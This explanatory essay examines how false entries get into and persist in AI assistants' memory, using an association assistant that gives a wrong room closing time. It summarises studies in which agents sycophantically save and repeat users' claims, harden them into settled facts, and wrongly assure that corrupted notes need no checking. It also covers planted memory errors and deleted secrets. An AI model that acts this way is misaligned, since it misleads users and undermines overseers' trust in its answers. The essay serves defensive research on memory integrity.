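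A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer a hoax had already lasted, the more likely it was to continue, so hoaxes can't all have had the same constant chance of discovery each day. Editors probably removed the obvious hoaxes first, leaving those that were convincing or that few people read.

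The secretary's check is therefore the association's best chance to catch an error. She shouldn't expect errors that get past it to keep coming to light at the same rate as the early ones.

Hoaxes with fewer daily readers tended to last longer, as the calculation above would suggest, but the correlation was weak (−0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1). There were 375 hoaxes with more than 1,000 views, and 24 of those had more than 10,000. If 2% of readers had reported what they saw, a hoax would have had almost no chance of reaching 1,000 views, so the reporting rate for these articles must have been far lower.

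The researchers also asked whether a hoax survives for a constant expected number of views, as it would if each reader had the same chance of exposing it. They rejected this because long-lived hoaxes had more views in total. That comparison is less decisive than it seems, since a hoax that goes undetected by luck also gets more views the longer it stays online. The very large view counts are better evidence that some hoaxes were much harder to spot than others.

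Readers are not very good at spotting hoaxes. In a separate experiment, people saw pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and had to pick the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to trust articles that looked well formatted. A member who reads "the side room closes at 23:00" has even less information for judging whether it is true.

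The study probably underestimates how long hoaxes last, because it includes only those that editors have found. It also covers whole articles, whereas a wrong correction is more like one false sentence in a good article. Magnus's *Fibs in Wikipedia* describes a small test of such sentences in late 2007. One of them credited the philosopher Bertrand Russell with a volume of poems under the name Christian Bellows, and the results list it as not fixed. Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found surprisingly similar results, although both the site and its community had changed.

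Some false statements spread widely before anyone removes them. In July 2008, a 17-year-old student added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, claiming that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". The nickname stayed in the article for six years. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and a few books from university presses repeated it, and Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as a source. By then, an editor who checked the nickname would have found a respectable publication that seemed to confirm it.

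The welcome leaflet could mislead the secretary in the same way if she rechecks the side room entry a year later.

### Claims that an agent saves by itself

Some agents save claims as notes without anyone approving them. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* introduces the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, which measures how these notes affect later answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. The researchers presented each of 100 claims in sixteen ways and ran the resulting 1,600 tasks with sixteen models. They used two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which give a model tools and lasting notes.

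Each task starts with a chat in which a simulated user makes a claim. The software then erases the conversation and opens a new chat with three questions, so the claim can carry over only through notes the agent has written. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never the right way to clear a cluttered room, and prefers to catalogue and store everything under a scheme called "Sentimental Archiving". When the user asks in the new chat for a guide to help clients tackle clutter, without mentioning the scheme, the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

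Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The second figure is above zero because a model can favour the same view without having read it in a note. The scoring is also strict, because a run can count as a failure if just one of the three answers treats the claim as an equally good alternative.

The newest models failed less often than the models they replaced, but a saved claim still raised their failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. For the models they replaced, the rate rose from 47.3% to 75.9%. A saved claim also raised the failure rate when the later questions came from a different field than the claim, from 17.8% to 43.4%.

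The agents chose which claims to save, so these differences aren't purely the effect of saving. A model may be more likely both to save a convincing claim and to repeat it later. The gap shrinks from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task, and to 25.3 points when comparing runs with the same model and framework. The notes themselves therefore probably matter, although some of the remaining gap may come from which claims the agents chose.

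The agents often made a claim sound more certain when they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, they recorded it as a settled preference, a background fact or a standard procedure, which gave it more authority than the user had. In 25.0%, they left out where the claim came from. In the association's case, "a member thinks the side room closes at 23:00" would become "the side room closes at 23:00", and a reader could not tell that the time still needed checking.

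How a user phrased a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims when the user presented them as a written note but only 23% of the same claims when presented as opinions. Repeating a claim in pieces through the chat hardly changed how often the agents saved it but made later answers slightly more likely to rely on it.

Few of these were factual claims, like a closing time. Half came from personal disputes on an online advice forum, where the benchmark treats the most popular comment as the right view, and most of the others were preferences. The results are therefore good evidence that saved notes influence later answers, but weaker evidence about factual corrections. A model may more easily reject a false statement about a well-known fact than a bad opinion, but this doesn't help with the side room, because the model never learned when it closes.

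### What helped against saved claims

The researchers tried several countermeasures, all with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the percentage of later chats that relied on the claim when the new questions were on the same subject.

| Countermeasure | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
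| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

The improvements look small partly because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only about 23% of runs. Across all tasks, the failure rate without a saved claim was 30.0% in Hermes-Agent and 32.6% in OpenClaw, so even a perfect clean-up of the notes would probably not lower failure rates below that. Two requests to edit the notes were enough to reach this level.

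Yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after those two requests, so searching the notes for an old claim would have given a misleading picture of its influence on the answers. The agents may have marked the claims as doubtful instead of deleting them. If so, a later summary that left out the doubt could restore a claim's influence.

Preventing the assistant from saving the note worked about as well as editing it. A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. A mild warning lowered it by only about two percentage points.

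Fewer notes can't explain all of that improvement. In Hermes-Agent, the strong instruction reduced the share of runs with a saved claim by 8.6 percentage points. Even if saving a claim raised a run's failure rate by the full 32.5 points, this reduction would lower the overall failure rate by only 2.8 points, less than half of the observed 6-point drop. The instruction probably also changed how the agent worded the notes it still made, since fewer of them gave the claim extra authority.

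Treating every note as unverified gave the best results, but it would suit a personal agent better than the association's assistant, which is meant to rely on entries the secretary has checked. If the assistant treated every entry as equally doubtful, it would also give the correct time for the community hall with less confidence.

### When a model checks its own memory

One safeguard would be to have the assistant check its memory for mistakes. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by planting known errors in an assistant that remembers long conversations with pictures. The assistant writes notes, merges them with older ones, and retrieves some of them to answer each question.

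The researchers planted a distortion by replacing a fact in the assistant's notes with a plausible wrong value, and an omission by removing the fact. They then replayed the rest of the conversation and asked a question the assistant had answered correctly before. Because a replay can change an answer by chance, they ran each replay again with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences.

| | Distortion | Omission |
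|---|---|---|
| Error still in memory at the end of the conversation | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers after the planted error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after the harmless edit | 2% | 3% |
| Share of the wrong answers that cited the altered note | 97% | 62% |

Nearly all the wrong answers after a distortion therefore came with a citation. A user who followed the citation would have found a note that matched the answer.

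A distortion raised the share of wrong answers by 10 percentage points when another note or picture still contained the correct fact, and by 68 points when the altered notes were the only evidence. The side room is the second, more dangerous case, because the assistant has only one entry about it and nothing to compare that entry with.

The model was poor at finding distortions by itself. When nobody told it that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases. When told, it mostly attributed the error to misreading a correct note. Given up to five attempts, it correctly traced 57% of the distortions to the writing of the note.

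A wrong figure in a note can be harder to detect than a missing one. In one conversation, the assistant had said that placing a warehouse near airports could cut delivery times by 20–40%. The researchers replaced that figure in the note with "a significant amount". When the assistant later had to state the size of the saving, it answered "a significant amount", reviewed its work and concluded that "no further evidence is needed". A separate step detected that the note lacked a figure and rewrote it from the original conversation. If the note had contained a wrong figure, nothing would have seemed to be missing.

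Going back to the original conversation helped because the error entered later, when the assistant wrote its note. In the side room case, the member's original message was already wrong, so rereading it would turn up 23:00 again. The assistant could find the mistake only by checking the records of the room's hours. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if every note and every earlier version contains the same wrong value, finding it will probably take a signal from outside the memory. A member's flag is one such signal.

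Self-checking every answer also does some harm. In a test without planted errors, the system checked all its answers without knowing which were wrong. It fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong. That is a net gain, but an operator who knows only that the assistant has checked an answer can't tell whether the check improved it.

### When agents repeat old mistakes

An agent can also repeat an error by copying how it handled an earlier task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store finished tasks and use similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. This helps when the stored work is good, but a bad example leads to another bad result, which the agent may then store as another example.

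They compared four rules for what to store, using one agent that answers questions about medical records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent added to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
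| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Storing only what a language model approved helped a great deal with medical records but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing. The strictest rule did best every time. Xiong and colleagues describe it as human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each result with the known answer. A real reviewer would make mistakes, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what the association's secretary could achieve.

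To see whether errors were building up, the researchers gave the driving agent the same examples with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The agent did better with the corrected examples. The gap grew over time when the agent had stored everything or relied on the language model's approval, but gradually closed under the strict rule. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and newer models may follow bad examples less readily.

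Removing memories can do harm too if the judge is unreliable. When the language model also decided which stored examples had been unhelpful, deleting them lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. When the examples were judged against known answers instead, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%.

### When a deleted error comes back

An agent that draws general rules from its work can recreate a rule that someone has deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A faulty rule influences how the agent carries out a task, and the agent records what it did. When it later looks for lessons in its records, it finds the behaviour that the faulty rule produced and writes a new rule with the same fault. Deleting the original rule does not change those records or any rules that the agent has already drawn from them.

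There is suggestive evidence that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues classed a rule as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. For each new rule, they then checked which earlier rules the agent had been shown when it produced the records the new rule was based on. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more often suspect if one of those earlier rules was suspect, and in one setting the gap was 55 points. But difficult tasks could make both the old rule and the new one look bad. The researchers present the result as an association and don't claim that the new rules inherited specific errors.

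They also compared agents that kept their rules with agents that wrote advice for one task and then discarded it. Both kept the records of past tasks. Discarding the advice raised the success rate in all four comparisons, by between 3.3 and 28.0 percentage points. The largest gain was in simulated household tasks, where an older model succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept it. This is good evidence that keeping rules can hurt, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from regeneration, because an agent that keeps a bad rule can also simply reuse it.

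Another test measured the immediate effect of false rules. An agent completed 23% of 30 tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules, and 20% with false ones. False rules gave none of the benefit of correct ones, but the agent completed only about one task fewer than it did with no rules, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Misleading comments had a similarly small effect on FBNet.

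Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened the rules of an agent shopping in a simulated online store, the agent's success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding screened rules to an agent that otherwise discarded its advice lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers report no measure of uncertainty for these figures. A rule that is right for one purchase may not help with the next, so passing a check doesn't make it worth applying everywhere.

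This is one reason to be careful about applying the results to factual answers. A rule for finding a product may be sound where the agent learned it but too general to work elsewhere. The closing time of the side room is a fact about one room, and a reviewer can check it against a record. Storing a verified fact should therefore be safer than storing a rule an agent worked out from its own experience. The task benchmarks are more useful for showing what happens when nobody checks what goes into memory, and why past work that looks successful in the record may still be wrong.

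They also suggest which assistants are at risk of relearning a deleted error. An assistant that answers only from the minutes, the house rules and reviewed entries can't infer a new closing time from members' bookings. It could if the association also let it take bookings and summarise "how the rooms are normally used". A few months of Saturday parties until 23:00 would then look like good evidence that the side room is open until 23:00, even after the secretary has deleted the entry that led members to book those hours.

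## Finding and undoing a wrong correction

Suppose a family hires the side room for Saturday 16 January 2027, plans a party until 23:00 because of the assistant's answer, and has to leave when the caretaker locks up at 21:00. They write to the secretary on Monday, when the false entry has been live for 52 days, since 27 November. She can undo it in several ways, some of which leave much more of the damage in place.

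| Action | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the entry from one answer | The model doesn't see 23:00 this time | The entry is still in the store, and the next search may fetch it |
| Retract the entry | The search stops selecting it | Its text and history, for anyone who needs to look them up |
| Delete the entry | Its text leaves the store | Copies elsewhere, and perhaps no evidence of what went wrong |
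| Restore the earlier version | The store goes back to what it held before 27 November | The leaflet, the bookings and people's plans |
| Repair the effects | Someone corrects the leaflet and the bookings and warns the people concerned | Whatever nobody can undo, such as the party that ended early |

### Hiding an entry and retracting it

Leaving a stored entry out of the prompt and retracting it look the same at first, because the model receives the same text either way. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) compares the two. It describes a design for an assistant that keeps everything it has learned from its users in one store, which people can read and edit. The researchers took 44 items from a public set of long conversations in which a user gives a value and later replaces it. For each question, software selected four stored statements for the prompt. The researchers either left the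 outdated statement out of the prompt or retracted it from the store, then asked the question again on the next turn.

The table shows the number of items out of 44. Where there are three figures, they are for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, all small models.

| | Left out of the prompt | Retracted from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 29, 31, 29 | 29, 31, 29 |
| Outdated statement back on the next turn | 31 | 0 |
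| Correct on the next turn | 19, 23, 20 | 29, 31, 29 |
| Model could still give the earlier value | 0, 0, 0 | 17, 14, 17 |

The first two rows follow from the design. Leaving a statement out of one prompt doesn't change the store, so the software selected it again whenever it ranked among the top four. The more informative result is that each model answered eight to ten fewer items correctly when the statement returned, though the size of that drop is uncertain with only 44 items. The test also had no live users, as Minji Park, the first author, acknowledges in an interview (Smith (2026), *Interview with Minji Park*).

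The last row shows an advantage of retraction over deletion. If a member asks in February why the assistant gave 23:00 in December, someone can still look up the retracted entry. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Kumiho, a system that similarly keeps every version of a memory, marks the active one, and leaves the others out of normal searches.

Deletion is the right choice for private information, but it can be hard to carry out. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that one version of mem0, a widely used memory program, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. That copy would help a secretary investigating a closing time, but it would also preserve a note about a member's health after the member had asked the association to erase it.

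### Who may retract an entry

Park and her colleagues think the user should decide when a stored fact no longer applies. If a meeting has moved, the person who moved it knows this better than the model does. They also want the correction to change the store, since a sentence typed into the conversation may be missing from a later prompt. This fits the earlier finding that editing a saved note works better than taking a claim back in conversation.

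This is a good rule for a personal assistant, but in a shared store it conflicts with prior review. The member who proposed 23:00 for the side room also believed they knew the hours.

The conflict is smaller if the association treats retracting and replacing differently. Retracting the side room entry leaves members without an answer, which is usually less harmful than a false one. The association could therefore let the caretaker retract any entry about opening hours at once and have the secretary check his decision the next day. A new closing time would still need her approval first.

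Retraction isn't always the safer choice, though. If someone retracts the entry with the defibrillator's location, a member may lose minutes looking for it. The assistant should keep giving that location, with a warning, until a second person checks it.

### Restoring the last good version

The secretary retracts the side room entry before she investigates, so that the assistant doesn't give anyone else 23:00 in the meantime. Then she looks for the last good version. Before 27 November there was no entry, and the assistant replied that it didn't have the side room's hours, which was unhelpful but true.

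To give members the right time, she needs a new entry. She finds the room's hire terms, which nobody had added to the assistant's documents, and they give the closing time as 21:00. After the new entry passes the same check as any other correction, she publishes it: "The side room closes at 21:00 every day, including Saturdays."

She should restore only this entry, not the whole store. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every change to an agent's memory and saves a complete copy after each one. Restoring a copy brings back the entire memory as it was and discards all later versions. If the secretary has approved eleven other corrections since 27 November, she would lose those too. Restoring the whole store makes more sense when a faulty program has changed many entries and nobody can tell which.

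ChronoMem also lets users describe the version they want in ordinary words, such as "go back to before the Paris trip". It picked exactly the right version for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another, so the secretary should choose the version by its number or date.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned since is even less reliable. On the first benchmark, models given only this instruction, with their memory unchanged, scored between 0.9 and 2.8 out of 100 for their answers. They scored between 31.3 and 38.5 after ChronoMem restored an earlier copy of the memory. These were small models, and stronger ones would probably follow the instruction better. But if the software removes the false entry from memory, the answer doesn't depend on how well the model can ignore it.

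### Finding the descendants

Some assistants derive new notes from earlier information without being asked. *Forget the Lineage* describes a test in which memory software wrote 967 such notes from 2,795 messages.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a deleted message can still affect answers. They gave an agent a message containing a secret code, let software summarise the agent's memory, and deleted the original message. A second agent went through the same steps without seeing the code. When they asked each agent for the code once, the first gave it in about two thirds of cases and the second never did. This is unsurprising, since the summary repeated the message word for word.

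In another of their experiments, with a more worrying result, the complete code was gone, but its three parts remained in separate notes and the agent knew the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. The association could have the same problem if the side room is listed in one document as keeping the same hours as the hall, and the hall's hours are in another. The assistant could then work out 23:00 again, although a search for that time next to "side room" would find nothing.

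In the settings tested, the agent stopped giving the code once the software had removed or rebuilt every summary that used the deleted message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes the same kind of repair, in which the software keeps a list of the messages behind each summary and, when one is deleted, rewrites the summary from the rest.

The order of the repairs matters too. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws every known descendant, then rebuilds what it can from valid sources and tests the results. It republishes an item only if that item and any repaired items it depends on pass. For the association, this means taking the leaflet off the website before anyone rewrites it. Six existing memory systems, none of which had such a procedure, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. MEMOREPAIR left none in use, but after a correction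 it republished repaired versions of only 45.1% of the repair candidates on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other.

That result of zero depends on complete provenance. When the researchers removed 1% of the links between items and their sources, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing it was 61.8%. These figures are close to what a simple model predicts. If the software can trace an item only when all of *k* links are intact, and each link is missing with probability *d*, the share it fails to find is

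1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ.

With *k* = 19, this gives 17% for *d* = 0.01 and 62% for *d* = 0.05. The association's chains are much shorter, since the leaflet is one step from the assistant's answer. But their links are missing more often, because the volunteer who copied the time had no reason to tell anyone.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a memory's citations may cover only part of the history behind it, so its audit also searches earlier conversations. The secretary instead needs to search everything written since 27 November. She can look for "side room" in the leaflet, the newsletter and the website, list the bookings that end after 21:00, and ask the volunteers what they have copied.

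### Retesting the answer

An error can disappear from ordinary conversation and still be in the assistant's memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, built 144 conversations of 15 turns each and planted one error in the assistant's answer at the third turn. The error could reach later answers if the assistant saved it in memory or if the user took it for granted in the next question. For example, a member who has been told 23:00 might ask, "Can the band play in the side room until 22:30?", and the assistant might answer about the noise rules without questioning the time.

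To separate these paths, the researchers ran each conversation four times, with the error only in memory, only in the user's questions, in both, and in neither. They kept only the conversations in which the error had reached the memory. When the error was in both places, the first answer afterwards contained it more often than when it was in neither, by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. By the end of the conversation, twelve turns after the error, the difference had fallen to 4 and 7 points. Direct questions about the fact continued to produce the error for longer.

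The researchers then tried to repair the damage shortly after the error. The table shows how much more often a direct question still produced the error than it did in conversations that never contained it.

| What they restored | Remaining effect (percentage points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 | – |
| The conversation and the questions that followed from it | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
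| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Repairing the memory helped most, but it left almost a third of the effect in place. The repair test used one small model, simulated users and a memory that the software rewrote after every turn, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. In another design, which kept each exchange as a separate note, the error stayed in memory much longer. The association's store also keeps separate entries, so the secretary shouldn't expect a false one to fade.

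She therefore has to deal with open conversations as well as the entry. If a member returns to a chat from December, its context still contains 23:00. The software can close such chats or add the corrected time to them.

Park and colleagues suggest three checks when retesting any edit: the answer it concerns should change, unrelated answers should stay the same, and undoing the edit should bring back the earlier behaviour. In a fresh conversation, the secretary asks when the side room closes on Saturday, and the assistant should answer 21:00. When she asks about the community hall, it should still answer 23:00. She then hides the new entry and asks about the side room again. If the assistant says it doesn't have the hours, the old error is probably gone from its documents. If it answers 23:00, it has found another copy of the error, perhaps in the leaflet.

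She should read these answers herself, because a program that searches for "23:00" would miss "eleven at night". Saleh and colleagues had a similar problem. When a model's reply included the secret code in a part that the scoring program didn't check, the program counted the attempt as a failure to recover the code.

### Telling the people who acted on the wrong time

If someone asked about the side room every five days, the assistant gave the wrong time about ten times in 52 days. A log that links each answer to the entries used to produce it lets the secretary find those conversations. She can write to members who were logged in and to everyone with a late booking. To reach the rest, she can put a notice on the door and in the newsletter.

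The message should help people change their plans: "The assistant told some members that the side room is open until 23:00 on Saturdays. It closes at 21:00. If you have booked it for later, please contact me by Friday and I will try to move you to the community hall." The association should also refund anyone who relied on the wrong answer and was charged for overrunning. It may apologise to the January family and refund their hire fee, but it can't undo their party ending two hours early.

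Finally, she adds the reason for the error to the retracted entry: "The minutes of 14 October cover only the community hall." Somebody with an old leaflet may well submit 23:00 again, and this note will keep the next reviewer from repeating the mistake. Software could also block the old claim, but Saleh and colleagues warn that their filter recognises only exact text, so it would miss "11 pm" if the blocked entry said "23:00".

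### Checking an entry before using it

An assistant could also catch some errors by checking an entry's source before it answers. That takes time, so the system in *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) answers from short summaries and opens the original records only when a summary isn't sufficient. This cut the text the model had to read by 54.1%, with accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 87.3% when it always used the originals. But a false entry can also seem sufficient. "The side room closes at 23:00 on Saturdays" fully answers the member's question, so the system would have little reason to check the original record.

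Models can also use their checks on the wrong entries. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave each of six recent models six notes and let it check the sources of two. One note said not to reuse a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn that ban. The models checked this note in 20.1% of trials, less often than if they had chosen at random (33%). When the note contained no ban, they checked it in 66.9% of trials. When the ban was outdated, they followed it in 116 of 150 cases. When the software used one of the two checks on that note, only 5 of 150 decisions went against the current record.

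The software could do this only because Nakayashiki knew which note was outdated. In a related test, a general instruction to prefer notes that limit an action under consideration worked just as well. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each note made no clear difference.

Training may make models more likely to check stored memories. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on online shopping tasks that came with misleading instructions. The model first learned from examples of succeeding despite the instructions, then practised with rewards for success. They never trained it to check memories, but they tested whether the training carried over to that. The model answered 30 questions three times each, with a correct memory, a false one or none, and could always search an archive of the original material.

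| | Before training | After the examples | After practice with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memory: searched the archive | 65.6% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| False memory: answered correctly | 10.0% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| Correct memory: searched the archive | 72.2% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Correct memory: answered correctly | 95.6% | 92.2% | 94.4% |

The trained model still made good use of correct memories. With false ones, it searched more often but answered only three or four more questions correctly out of 90, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Searching to check a doubtful entry also helps only if the search can find the right record. With no memory, the untrained model always searched the archive and still answered only 21.1% of the questions correctly.

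The side room entry would be easier to check, because it cites an item in the minutes. A capable model that opened the item could detect that it concerns only the community hall. But the model couldn't have found 21:00 until someone added the hire terms to its documents.

### Finding the next error sooner

The association found this error because a family complained. It could have found it earlier with one or more of these safeguards:

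| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A source that doesn't support the entry, if someone reopens it | Copies that nobody recorded |
| Append-only log, which never overwrites old versions | When an error arrived and which answers used it | Whether an entry is true |
| Expiry or recheck date | Errors that nobody reports | Harm before that date, or a reviewer who misreads the source again |
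| Alert when a source changes | A true entry that has become outdated | An entry that was wrong from the start |
| Random audit | Errors in entries that few people use | Any entry not yet drawn |
| Comparing answers with the entry hidden | An entry's influence, and copies elsewhere | Whether the answer is true |

Provenance and logs mainly help once someone suspects an error. Even then, a chronological list of events may not show which one caused a wrong answer. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records which texts went into and came out of each step of a memory system. When a model used such records to look for the faulty step in 160 real failures, the best method found it in 46% of cases, compared with 19% when the model read the log all at once. The model also had the correct answer to each question, which a secretary often lacks at the start. Logs can also be unreliable, as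 when Grokipedia's marked accepted edits as rejected.

An expiry date takes effect even if nobody is paying attention. With a limit of six months, the side room entry would have stopped working in late May at the latest. But if the store holds 200 entries, that limit means 400 rechecks a year, which would take up almost eight of the ten checks the secretary can manage each week. She could give short limits to facts that change often and longer ones to the rest. When an entry expires, the assistant should say that it can't confirm the answer rather than go back to an older answer, which could bring back an older mistake.

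Alerts should cover more than the cited document. The minutes of 14 October will never change, so an alert tied only to that file would miss a new decision in March. The software should look for any new record that mentions the hall or its hours. It should then prompt the secretary to check the entry, since Nakayashiki's models made little use of a date displayed beside a note.

Audits work best on entries that few people use, because members have had little chance to report errors in them. Suppose 5% of entries are wrong when published and members report 2% of wrong answers. If an entry has been used in 20 answers without a complaint, the chance that it is wrong has fallen only from 5% to about 3.4%. After 500 answers without a complaint, the chance is close to zero.

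The secretary should also frequently audit entries about matters such as hardship grants, even if few people use them, because members rarely find out when such an answer is wrong.

She should still draw the entries at random within each group, so that she can estimate how many errors the store contains. If she draws rarely used entries three times as often as the others, each error among them should count a third as much in that estimate. Another member should do some of the audits without seeing the entry first, because someone who misread the minutes once may misread them the same way again.
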